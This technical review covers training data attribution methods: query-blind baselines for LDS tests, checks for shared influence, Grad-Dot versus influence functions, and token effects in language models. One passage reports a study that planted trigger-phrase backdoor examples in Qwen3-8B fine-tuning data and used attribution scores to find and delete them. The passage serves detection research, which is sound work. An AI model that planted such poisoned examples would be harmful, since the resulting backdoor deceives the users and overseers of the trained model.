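The bound also means that a query-blind score can match a given LDS only if $\bar r$ is at least the square of that LDS. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of compressed gradients for language models, reports LDS values for its method on a small GPT-2 that range from 0.14 to 0.34, depending on how much storage each example gets. The bound would allow a query-blind score to match the lower value if $\bar r$ were 0.02, and the higher value if it were 0.12. The five methods *LoRIF* compares against all use the query, so its results don't show how a query-blind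 ranking would have done.

The same reasoning applies to leave-one-out tests, which delete single sequences instead of sampling subsets. For each of 50 random seeds, *LoRIF* trained one model on 1,024 Wikipedia sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured changes in loss, compared with 0.365 for LoGra. A single ranking of the 50 deleted sequences, used for every query, could reach 0.397 only if the changes for different queries had an average rank correlation with each other of at least 0.16.

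### Measuring the ceiling without the shared noise

Anyone with the outputs from an LDS evaluation can compute $\bar r$ without further training. For example, Heo and colleagues took their GPT-2 outputs from 100 subsets that the makers of the software package Kronfluence had released.

The noise that queries share within a training run, which Vary and colleagues also point out, can inflate the result, because it makes the outputs look more alike than the data alone would make them. Let $\bar r_F$ be the mean correlation between the expected outputs and $\bar r_\varepsilon$ the mean correlation between the noise terms. With $R$ runs per subset and the same noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ for every query,

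$$\bar r_R = \frac{\bar r_F + (\lambda/R)\,\bar r_\varepsilon}{1+\lambda/R}$$

Averaging over seeds reduces the inflation slowly. Dividing the runs for each subset into two groups with different seeds gives a better estimate. Correlating each query's average output in one group with every query's average output in the other excludes the shared noise, because no run is in both groups. The square root of the mean of these correlations is the highest average correlation expected from a query-blind score when each output is averaged over one group.

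The next table shows how far apart the two estimates can be. It uses $\lambda = 3.43$, which Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, and assumed values of $\bar r_F = 0.05$ and $\bar r_\varepsilon = 0.20$.

| Runs averaged per output | $\bar r$ with shared noise | Ceiling it implies | Ceiling from separate seed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.072 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

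Both estimates approach 0.22 as the number of runs grows. The inflated ceiling is still a valid upper limit, but with few runs it is too high to be very useful. Vary and colleagues released 40 seeds per subset for CIFAR-10, which can be split into two groups of 20.

### Four checks on the scores

The ceiling depends only on the queries and the retrained models. An experimenter can run four checks to find out how much a scorer relies on a shared component. The first check needs no retrained models.

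That check counts how many examples two queries have in common among their top $k$. If the lists were independent random draws from $n$ training examples, the expected overlap would be $k^2/n$, which is 0.2 examples for $k = 100$ and $n = 50{,}000$. There is no need to compare every pair of lists. If $c_i$ of the $Q$ lists contain example $i$, the average overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{Q(Q-1)}$$

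An average overlap far above chance means that the same examples recur across queries. It helps to separate same-class pairs of queries from different-class pairs. Two cat queries whose lists contain only cats would share two examples by chance if the training set has 5,000 cats, so a large overlap between queries from different classes is a clearer warning that the score depends little on the query.

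The 10,000 top-five lists that Barshan and colleagues collected with an influence function contained only 4,869 different images, whereas random lists would have contained about 31,600. If those 4,869 images had appeared equally often, two lists would have shared 0.0046 images on average, compared with 0.0005 by chance. Unequal use can only raise this average, so the overlap was at least nine times the chance level. RelatIF's lists came much closer to random. Overlap also has causes other than hard examples. In the diffusion experiments by Liu and colleagues, CLIP's picks, which don't depend on losses or gradients, covered 13,025 images, whereas random lists would have covered about 16,600.

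Overlap ignores examples below the cutoff, which also enter the sums in LDS. The next check therefore scores each query with the attributions of another. It uses the existing predictions, correlating each query's predictions with every query's outputs. The average over matching pairs is the ordinary LDS, and the average over mismatched pairs shows how much of the correlation remains when the attributions come from a different query. The two averages are identical for a scorer that ignores the query. A mismatched average near zero means that the scores are predictive only for the query they were computed for. A separate average over mismatched pairs within a class shows whether the scores carry any information beyond the query's label.

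Swapping can understate how well a single ranking would do, because scores taken from another query still contain that query's specific effects and noise. Replacing every query's scores with the mean over queries cancels most of both. The mean should leave out the query under test, and each query's scores should first be divided by their standard deviation so that a few queries with large gradients don't dominate. If the averaged scores give the same LDS as the original ones, the original scores' dependence on the query did not improve the LDS.

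The last check subtracts the mean score across queries from each query's scores, example by example, and recalculates LDS. For a scorer of the form $g_q^\top R\,g_z$, this is equivalent to subtracting the mean query gradient from $g_q$. Some queries contain more of the shared component than others, so it is better to fit a multiple of the mean to each query's scores and subtract that. The remaining LDS comes from differences between queries. Subtracting $\bar z$ from the standardised outputs as well makes the check stricter, because any query-blind prediction then has an average covariance of exactly zero with them. It also removes some of the noise that the queries share.

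The table gives results for three hypothetical scorers, assuming many queries and a shared component that makes up 9% of the variance in each output. The third scorer's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the shared component and at 0.2 with the part specific to the query.

| Scorer predicts | Original scores | Another query's scores | Mean over queries | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared component | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No scores left |
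| Only query-specific effects | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Some of each | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The first two scorers have the same LDS and would tie in a published comparison, though one of them uses no information about the query. The third keeps half its LDS in the swap, but a single ranking based on its averaged scores does better, reaching 0.30, so most of its LDS is available without the query. It also contains query-specific information, since 0.24 remains after the subtraction.

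#### The same checks in a removal test

Swapping the query in a removal test takes almost no extra compute. After deleting the top examples for one query and retraining, the experimenter can run the new model on all the other queries too. If their predictions flip as often as the intended query's, the deletion has damaged the model in general.

Testing a difficulty ranking also takes far fewer training runs than testing an attribution method, because the same examples are deleted for every query. With six deletion sizes and three seeds, the ranking needs 18 runs, compared with up to 1,800 for an attribution method tested on 100 queries.

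Much of a scorer's advantage may come from using the query's class. Bae and colleagues controlled for this with a baseline that deletes random examples from that class. A stronger control would delete the hardest examples in the class, which takes 180 runs for ten classes. A scorer can beat this control only by using information about the query other than its label.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) shows that attribution methods can beat a random baseline without a trained network. The study trained a small network on 500 examples, chose 100 test examples that the network classified correctly, and scored the training data with four attribution methods, using both the trained network and one with random parameters. In the removal test, all four methods beat random deletion even with the untrained network. That network had learned nothing about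 which examples are hard, so its advantage probably came from the labels and the similarity of the raw inputs.

### Tests that pool their queries

Some retraining tests can't detect whether a score depends on the query, because they combine many queries before ranking the examples. Heo and colleagues used such a test to evaluate their one-bit gradient compression. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and ranked the training blocks by their summed influence on the first 50 validation blocks. They deleted between 50 and 300 blocks from the top of the ranking, retrained with five seeds, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the same 50 validation blocks.

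Summing the scores, like mean attribution, combines the 50 queries into one, so each method supplies a single ranking. A good query-blind ranking would be at no disadvantage, since the test doesn't measure how well a method identifies which of the 50 validation blocks a training block affects.

Pooling also increases the proportion of variance that comes from the shared component. Suppose again that this component accounts for 9% of the variance in each query's loss and that the rest is independent between queries. Averaging over 50 queries leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the rest by 50, so the shared part makes up 83% of the variance in the average. A score that predicted the shared part perfectly would have a correlation of 0.91 with the average, compared with 0.30 for a single query.

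Heo and colleagues compared their method with random deletion, other compression methods, two influence functions and Grad-Dot, but not with a ranking by loss or gradient length. The test suits their main question, whether compression preserves a useful ranking, and they also measured LDS for each query separately. But the test can't show that the ranking is specific to the 50 blocks. Measuring perplexity on the other 431 validation blocks would help without new training, since a similar rise there would suggest a general effect.

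Restricting the candidates can also hide a score's failure to depend on the query. Tailor and colleagues planted small patterns in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, using a different pattern and a different wrong label for each original class. Given a test image with one of the patterns, a scorer had to find the 50 training images that carried it. Random selection found 1.1% of them in its top 50, which implies a pool of about 5,000 candidates, evidently all with the same label. Every planted image in that pool was a correct answer, so a fixed ranking of images by how likely they were to have been tampered with could have scored perfectly. Tailor and colleagues' best method found all 50, the influence function 5.8% and Grad-Dot 1.0%, but the test can't show whether success depended on anything about the query beyond its label. Drawing candidates from all 50,000 images would fix this, because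 a single top-50 list used for every query could then find at most 10% of the planted images on average over the ten patterns.

### Retraining results for query-blind rankings

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests choosing training examples by loss and by gradient length, alongside several attribution methods. It studies abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The target was the average log-probability of the desired response over 300 such questions. Each method selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers then replaced the selected responses with either abstentions or direct answers, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

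Examples chosen by an EK-FAC influence function had the largest and most lasting effects in both directions. When the new responses were abstentions, most of the other selection methods stayed much closer to random choice. These methods included loss, gradient length, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, TRAK and a probe of the model's internal representations. Luo and colleagues show these results only as curves, but the main experiment indicates their scale. The model originally abstained on 35.4% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples raised this to 38.5%, compared with 43.0% for the examples with the most positive influence scores and 49.0% for those with the most negative.

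This is evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the influence function's success, but it is a limited test of attribution. Rewriting a response adds new information, so the result shows which prompts are good places to insert an abstention, not which original examples shaped the model. When Luo and colleagues deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, the effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. In a parallel experiment on refusing unsafe requests, deleting the supposedly helpful examples and deleting the supposedly harmful ones gave the same score of 0.825 on the safety benchmark HarmBench.

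The experiment also pooled the 300 questions into one target, so it can't show whether the scores distinguish between individual questions. It does show some dependence on question type. The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types that made up most of the target. For questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones. A ranking of generally influential examples would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

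Response length may also have weakened the difficulty rankings. Luo and colleagues define the loss as a sum over the tokens of a response, so if they ranked examples by that sum, the loss baseline would have favoured long responses. Ranking by average loss per token might have done better or worse.

Tailor and colleagues tested a different kind of query-blind ranking. They averaged each method's scores over 500 CIFAR-10 test images, trained new models on only the top-ranked training images, and measured accuracy on the remaining test images. With 500 training images, random selection gave 30.8% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for the influence function and 15.7% for TRAK. Grad-Dot also did worse than random. Tailor and colleagues' own method, which avoids choosing redundant images, reached 35.3%.

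Much of the shortfall came from unbalanced classes. Forcing each method to choose equally from every class improved the attribution rankings substantially, though they stayed below Tailor and colleagues' method. The task also differs from a removal test, because an example that matters when the other 49,999 are present may be of little use in a training set of 500. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well averaged scores would do in LDS or deletion tests.

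In the removal test for individual queries, Tailor and colleagues compared their methods with random deletion, similarity of internal representations, Grad-Dot, TRAK and an influence function. They did not include a difficulty ranking, so the size of their methods' advantage over such a ranking is unknown.

### When a shared effect is the right target

One could object that these checks penalise scorers for being correct. If a mislabelled example raises the loss on every query, a scorer that ranks it highly for any one query has made an accurate prediction. Li and colleagues define influence as the expected change in a chosen behaviour after a chosen change to the training data and a chosen training process. This definition supports the objection because it doesn't require the effect to be confined to one query.

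For data cleaning, the shared effect matters most because the goal is to improve the model's performance over all the inputs it will receive. An example that damages many predictions therefore deserves more attention than one that damages a single prediction. Barshan and colleagues accept that returning the same high-loss examples for many queries may be desirable when the user wants to debug or improve the model. In that setting, a query-blind ranking is a reasonable baseline, and an attribution method has to find better examples to delete to justify its extra computation.

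However, a list of training examples that would be the same for any photograph does little to explain why a model misidentified a particular one, even if every example on the list has a real effect. A person asking for an explanation usually wants to know which examples affected this prediction more than they affected predictions in general. To make that comparison, the chosen behaviour $B$ can be defined as the loss on the query minus the average loss on a reference set of queries. Its gradient is then $g_q$ minus the mean gradient of that set, and the resulting scores are those of the subtraction check. The retraining test should then measure the same difference in loss.

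The choice of behaviour to measure can change the ranking even when the calculation is exact. Li and colleagues used logistic regression on small images of clothing to compare how the same one-step update affected several measures of the query. The ranking by effect on the correct class's raw output differed substantially from the ranking by effect on the loss. The amount of influence shared between queries may also depend on the measure, so $\bar r$ has to be computed from the same output that the scorer is meant to explain.

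## Testing whether curvature improves on the raw product

Experiments on whether curvature improves on Grad-Dot have produced conflicting results. When researchers continue training a finished model with and without an example, Grad-Dot initially predicts the effect better than most influence functions do. When they retrain on random subsets of the data, curvature methods usually predict better, in one case by a factor of five. Much of the conflict probably comes from how long the model trains before researchers measure the actual effect.

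### Further training as the reference

Someone who downloads a model usually can't rerun its training, so Wei and colleagues propose a reference that needs only the final parameters. They continue training the model on all of its data, then start again from the same parameters and continue without one example. The difference in the query's loss shows how sensitive the finished model is to that example:

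$$a(q,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(q,\theta+\Delta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta+\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_{-z}$ and $\Delta$ are the parameter changes without and with $z$, and the expectation averages over the random order of the training data. The second loss is needed because most networks stop training before reaching a minimum, so further training changes the query's loss even when no example is left out. In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues instead subtracted the average effect over all the left-out examples, because subtracting the full-data run left an offset that shifted from epoch to epoch on some datasets.

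Wei and colleagues tested eight scorers on six datasets. Two are small regression tasks, on concrete strength and building energy efficiency. FICO (credit records) and Folktables (US census records) are larger classification tasks. The other two are CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a set of film-review phrases labelled by sentiment. They trained a network with two hidden layers on each of the four tabular datasets and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned BERT on SST-2. They left out 100 examples one at a time for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the others, and averaged the effects over 100 random orderings. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours. They judged each scorer by the cosine similarity between its values for the left-out examples and the measured effects, which reflects sign and relative size but not overall scale.

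Grad-Dot's agreement with further training started among the highest and then fell as training continued. Grad-Cos was generally worse, as the derivation predicts, because the effect of a training step depends on the length of the gradient. Wei and colleagues computed influence functions with conjugate gradients and with LiSSA, which applies the inverse Hessian by summing a long series of terms. Agreement for both versions held steady or rose, and on Folktables conjugate gradients eventually overtook Grad-Dot. But neither version ever matched further training as closely as Grad-Dot did at its peak.

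Damping may explain part of that shortfall. Wei and colleagues used a value of 0.01 because it worked better than 0.001, and they saw agreement rise as damping increased. More damping moves an influence function towards Grad-Dot, so agreement should rise with damping if the raw product is the better predictor over short runs.

DataInf, a curvature method, produced scores very similar to Grad-Dot's, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95. Its formula subtracts a correction from a version of Grad-Dot that weights each layer separately, and this correction seems to have been small in these experiments. Comparing the two sets of scores requires no retraining, so it makes sense to do this before running an experiment to distinguish the two methods.

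Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 for every scorer. On SST-2, almost all the left-out phrases had effects close to zero, and only one or two had large effects in either direction. The same two phrases, "a fresh infusion" (labelled positive) and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" (labelled negative), had the largest effects on nearly every test sentence. A scorer could have found these two with hardly any information about the query, but it might have needed more to predict the direction of their effects. On CIFAR-10, many more of the large measured effects were helpful than harmful, and the gradient scores did not reproduce this imbalance well.

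None of the scorers predicted what would happen after retraining from scratch. On the two regression datasets, their agreement with leave-one-out retraining was close to zero. Training noise may be part of the reason, since it makes the effect of deleting one example hard to detect. Curvature methods did much better in the leave-one-out test from *LoRIF*, but that test averaged over 50 seeds.

### Why the raw product fades

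A quadratic loss shows how the length of training changes the right scorer. Leaving out an example removes the same push from each step of gradient descent, so the parameters drift away from where they would otherwise have been. In a direction with curvature $h$, the remaining examples pull them back, and each step shrinks the accumulated drift by a factor of $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $T$ steps, the drift per unit of push is

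$$w_T(h) = \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h)^t = \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

After one step, this weight equals $\eta$ in every direction, which gives Grad-Dot. With enough steps, it approaches $1/h$, the weight in an undamped influence function. In between, it is close to $1/(h+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$, so the right scorer is an influence function whose damping decreases as the run gets longer. The table shows this for a learning rate of 0.01.

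| Steps | Weight at curvature 1 | Weight at curvature 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 63 | 63 |
| No limit | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Grad-Dot uses a ratio of 1 however long training lasts, so it is almost right for 100 steps and badly wrong for 10,000. The undamped influence function uses a ratio of 100 and has the opposite problem. This pattern matches the shape of the curves that Wei and colleagues found, including the late crossover on Folktables, but it does not explain why influence functions stayed well short of perfect agreement. In a real network, gradients and curvature change as the parameters move, which makes both scorers less accurate. Wei and colleagues suggest that Grad-Dot loses accuracy faster when the final model is further from a minimum, because further training then moves the parameters more.

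The optimiser also affects the results. When Wei and colleagues used Adam for the further training on the tabular datasets, the patterns were broadly similar, but on Folktables Grad-Dot peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start. On the two regression datasets, the influence functions also peaked and then declined.

### Retraining on random subsets

*LoRIF* provides the cleanest evidence that curvature helps, comparing the LDS of Grad-Dot and LoGra on GPT-2 small and WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. Both methods used 575 GiB of projected training gradients, but LoGra also applied a damped inverse curvature matrix. Grad-Dot's LDS was 0.058 and LoGra's was 0.312. Once the gradients were stored and the matrix was fitted, scoring 487 queries took 210 seconds for Grad-Dot and 211 for LoGra, because loading gradients took nearly all of that time.

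LoGra still clearly outscored Grad-Dot, reaching 0.137 with one-sixteenth as many gradient dimensions. EK-FAC scored highest, at 0.394, but took 20 hours because it recomputed the training gradients.

The low-rank formula in *LoRIF* shows what the correction removes. It keeps only the $r$ directions with the highest curvature. Let $h_i$ be the curvature along direction $i$, $\lambda$ the damping, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ the components of the query and training gradients. Multiplying the score by $\lambda$, which leaves the ranking unchanged, gives

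$$\lambda\,s(q,z) = g_q^\top g_z - \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}\,a_i b_i$$

If $r$ is zero, the score is Grad-Dot. Each added term removes most of what the two gradients have in common along one high-curvature direction. *LoRIF* builds its curvature matrix from the training gradients, so the high-curvature directions are those in which gradients are large across the training set. These directions can make up most of a raw product, and subtracting them leaves more of what is particular to the pair. In the GPT-2 experiment, an $r$ far below the number of dimensions gave an LDS close to that of the full matrix.

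*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for curvature in image classification. The method perturbs the trained parameters with many small noisy gradient steps, while a penalty keeps them near their starting point. It records every example's loss along the way and scores a training example by how closely its loss varies with the query's. Flat directions get more weight because the parameters move further along them. To a first approximation, the score is a damped influence function, with the strength of the penalty acting as the damping.

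The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-9 retrained on 100 random subsets for each setting, with all 10,000 test images as queries. The Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both consistently beat Grad-Dot and TRAK. EK-FAC did slightly better when there were many training images to score and slightly worse when there were few. It was also about five times faster than the Bayesian influence function on this small network.

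The size of the advantage is uncertain. TRAK used a single checkpoint instead of its usual average over models. Results varied substantially over five repetitions of the whole experiment, although scores for the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and Grad-Dot tended to rise and fall together. The LDS formula that Kreer and colleagues print also differs from the standard one. It correlates predictions with losses across queries within each training subset, instead of across subsets for each query. If their code does the same, a method can score higher by distinguishing hard queries from easy ones, without capturing how training examples affect them.

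#### A short retraining run in a language model

Kreer and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text. Grad-Dot had an LDS of 0.198 (standard deviation 0.109), and EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221 (standard deviation 0.125). If the standard deviations are across the 256 evaluation texts, an unpaired 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.023 ± 0.020, so the evidence of a difference is weak.

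Each model was retrained for only eight steps from a fixed checkpoint, seeing half of 4,096 text sequences once in batches of 256. This is close to the further training whose effect Grad-Dot is meant to predict, so a small benefit from curvature is unsurprising. In a longer run, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on WikiText-2 for about 870 steps, and EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, reached an LDS of 0.464. That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because it includes TracIn with six checkpoints but not Grad-Dot.

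The Bayesian influence function reached only 0.110 on Pythia-14M, even after a wide search of settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling parameters in language models. The method estimates each score from 1,200 draws, which would leave an error of about 0.03 in a correlation even if the draws were independent. A method can therefore estimate a better quantity than Grad-Dot and still perform worse because its estimates are too noisy.

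#### A test with one training step

The large-model experiments in *LoRIF* fit the explanation based on training length less neatly. Retraining OLMo-3-7B on many subsets would have taken too much compute, so *LoRIF* used a one-step test like that of Li, Le and colleagues. Training on each scorer's top examples raised the probability of the query's target text by 0.411% for Grad-Dot and 0.546% for LoGra, each with a 95% interval of ±0.04 percentage points. LoGra's lead is a factor of 1.3, down from 5.4 in the LDS test, but under that explanation a one-step test should have favoured Grad-Dot.

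One possible reason is that Grad-Dot assumes a tiny step on one example, and a normal-sized step on a group of examples can have a different effect, especially if Grad-Dot selects examples with unusually long gradients. Projection noise may also affect the two scorers differently.

The number of dimensions mattered more than curvature in this test. LoRIF's score rose from 0.495% to 0.986% when it used 64 times as many dimensions, which its compressed storage makes practical. Grad-Dot could use the same storage and would probably gain as well. Comparing the larger version of LoRIF with the smaller version of Grad-Dot would therefore exaggerate the value of curvature.

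### A wrong target or a poor approximation

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, a setting where one can distinguish a wrong target from a poor approximation. A small penalty on large weights gives the model a unique minimum, so they could accurately compute both the effect of one training step and the response of the minimum for 1,000 queries and 1,000 training images.

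The rankings from the two effects had a Kendall correlation of 0.043, and the signs agreed for 51.7% of the images, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The rankings agreed more at the top, where the two lists of the top 5% of images shared 38.4% of their members, compared with 5% expected by chance. Examples with large errors probably appear near the top of both. Someone who compares only the top-ranked examples could therefore conclude that the choice of scorer hardly matters, even though the full rankings are almost uncorrelated.

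Taking five training steps instead of one barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.957). The quadratic formula predicts this, because a few small steps leave the weights of different directions nearly equal.

On this model, the influence function's target is the right one for predicting deletions. Li and colleagues gave each image in turn slightly more weight, found the new minimum, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from deleting each image and refitting. The correlation was 0.980 for the smallest change in weight and 0.771 for a change 10,000 times as large. Since the one-step ranking has almost nothing in common with the influence function's ranking, it must be a poor guide to deletion here. Estimating the one step more accurately would therefore not make Grad-Dot a good predictor of deletions.

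The influence function's advantage may not carry over to neural networks. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the one-step and influence-function rankings were again nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.058. The effects of extra weight also no longer predicted the effects of deletion, with correlations of −0.052 for a small change in weight and 0.060 for a larger one. Both methods can therefore estimate something other than the effect of deletion when a network has many possible solutions.

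#### What a more accurate inverse adds

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* keeps the target the same and changes only the accuracy of the approximation. Its method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's estimate of the inverse Hessian applied to a query gradient and refines it over a few hundred iterations. Each iteration computes a correction from the network's actual curvature on a batch of data, then uses EK-FAC to rescale it so that flat and steep directions improve at similar speeds. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so a difference in LDS should mainly reflect how accurately they apply the inverse.

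ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost all of the seven settings, which ranged from small regression networks to GPT-2. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. The improvement was especially large for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged version of ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, and ASTRA corrects the errors they cause. A weak result for EK-FAC on an image network is therefore poor evidence that curvature doesn't help.

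LiSSA can also approach the exact inverse, but it may need thousands of iterations. Public versions usually start from the query gradient, so the initial scores are exactly Grad-Dot's. Stopping after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ has nearly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With a step size of 0.01, stopping after 100 iterations is roughly equivalent to adding 1 to the damping, which can leave the scores close to Grad-Dot's.

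Low-curvature directions help predict the results of retraining. In the ASTRA experiments on two small image classifiers, the influence function was restricted to directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, and LDS fell as the threshold rose. LDS also kept rising with further iterations after the high-curvature directions had converged. Grad-Dot includes the low-curvature directions but gives them far less relative weight than the inverse curvature matrix does.

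Influence functions based on LiSSA performed poorly in several tests, including those Park and colleagues ran when they introduced TRAK in 2023. In some other tests, these influence functions did worse than the plain dot product. TRAK's strong results came from averaging over many models, and a single-model version agreed poorly with the results of further training in experiments by Wei and colleagues. The 2023 results remain a useful record of how those implementations performed, but ASTRA shows that part of their weakness came from the approximation.

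### Curvature and training history in searches for bad data

Li and colleagues also used Grad-Dot, TracIn and an influence function computed with LiSSA to search for harmful training data, then retrained and compared the results. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had wrong labels, and used each scorer to rank the images by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 images with trusted labels. The table gives the average precision of each search, which is about 0.2 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

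| Measured on the trusted images | Grad-Dot | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.401 | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| Correct class's raw output | 0.345 | 0.602 | 0.421 |
| Margin over the next class | 0.402 | 0.468 | 0.587 |

The influence function beat Grad-Dot on all three measures. Adding training history through TracIn helped on two of them but hurt on the loss. TracIn ranked first on the raw output and last on the loss, so the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of scorer.

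When the measure was the correct class's raw output, curvature made no difference at the top of the list: 99.5% of the top 1% of images had wrong labels under both Grad-Dot and the influence function. The benefit appeared further down, where deleting the top 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by 2.21 percentage points with the best version of the influence function and by 3.20 with the best version of TracIn. Grad-Dot raised it by between 0.22 and 0.62 points for deletions of 5% and 10%. The search pools all the trusted images, so it tests data cleaning rather than attribution to individual queries.

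In a second search, training history mattered far more than curvature. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 planted examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. They measured influence on the raw output for the wrong answer. Average precision was 0.221 for Grad-Dot, 0.193 for TRAK and 0.872 for TracIn. Deleting the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%. When the examples ranked highest by Grad-Dot or TRAK were deleted instead, the rate stayed close to its original level.

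TracIn differs from Grad-Dot by using several checkpoints, so Grad-Dot's main problem here was probably that it used only the last one. By then, the model may have fitted the planted examples so well that their gradients had almost vanished. An inverse matrix computed at the same checkpoint can do little to restore those gradients.

### A rival without gradients

Image models also have a baseline that needs no gradients from the model under study. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla and colleagues (2023) ranked training images by their similarity to the query in the features of a separate, self-supervised network. They reported that this rivalled or beat established attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with much less compute and memory. Their results suggest that visually similar training images often have the most effect on a classifier's prediction,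 so feature similarity is a sensible extra baseline for image models.

Later tests of related methods have been less favourable. In the diffusion experiments by Liu and colleagues, CLIP and DINO did clearly worse than the best gradient method. For GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* gives an LDS of only 0.010 for similarity between the model's internal representations. In the one-step test on OLMo-3-7B, representation similarity raised the target's probability by 0.144%, about a third of Grad-Dot's effect. These tests used different models and features from the original, so they don't contradict its results on image classifiers.

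Feature similarity lacks the error signals that loss gradients contain. In the search for wrong CIFAR-10 labels, similarity between representations had an average precision of 0.216, hardly better than random, because a mislabelled image of a cat still has the features of a cat. Li and colleagues then multiplied similarity by the errors of the query and the training example. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the average precision of a search for training examples with wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984. Including only one error was not enough. Including both makes the score much more like Grad-Dot, so Grad-Dot's advantage over plain similarity in such searches may come largely from the errors rather than the more detailed gradients.

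### When each scorer should win

Grad-Dot should do best when the question is about a short period of further training from a known checkpoint. For plain gradient descent, the quadratic formula gives a rough test. If $\eta T$ times the largest curvature of the average loss is well below 1, the right weights are nearly equal in every direction and a curvature correction changes little. A run of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 has $\eta T = 10$, so the correction starts to matter for curvatures around 0.1. Estimating the largest curvature takes fairly little compute because it doesn't require the full Hessian. Momentum and adaptive optimisers change the effective step size, so the test is only a guide for them.

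Grad-Dot is also the safer choice when the curvature estimate is poor, as with an undamped inverse fitted to one model or a sampling method with too few draws.

An influence function should outperform the raw product when the reference is a model retrained for many steps, provided that the approximation is accurate and keeps the low-curvature directions. The advantage should be largest when many training examples have large gradients in the same few directions, because the raw product then gives those directions too much weight. For convolutional networks, the full benefit requires a more accurate inverse than EK-FAC provides. If the projected gradients are already stored, even a modest improvement can justify the small amount of extra computation per query.

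Methods that use training history work better when the final model has fitted the important examples so closely that their gradients are almost zero. This is likely in fine-tuning runs with several passes over the data and in searches for planted examples. These methods need saved checkpoints, so they cannot be used on most downloaded models.

Feature similarity is most likely to perform competitively on image classifiers when the labels are mostly correct and the candidates share the query's class. It should perform worse than the alternatives when a training example's influence comes from its label or the requested answer.

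## What gradient products pick up in language models

A language model has a separate loss for each token it predicts in a training document. Grad-Dot combines the gradients of all these losses before comparing them with the query's gradient, so a few informative words can be outweighed by hundreds of unrelated ones. Changing the loss or how the tokens are combined can improve Grad-Dot more than a curvature correction does. Grad-Dot's similarity scores also often reflect an answer's format more than its subject.

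### Invented facts with known sources

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT from facts that exist nowhere else. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on documents about these facts, so it could only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. In one task, each fact is about a function that returns the same value for every input, and both the function's name and its value are new tokens. The documents explain the function in different styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The query asks for the function's output in wording that none of the documents uses.

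The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In some runs they also added one distractor per genuine document. A distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the correct value but names a different function. A second task, without distractors, uses rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase to Cedar.

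If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a scorer places in its top $N$. Random rankings have a recall of 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. Standard Grad-Dot, which averages the usual loss over a document's tokens, had an average recall of 0.07 on the functions, 0.00 on the functions with distractors and 0.04 on the sorting rules. EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, scored 0.59, 0.06 and 0.19, so curvature looks essential on these numbers.

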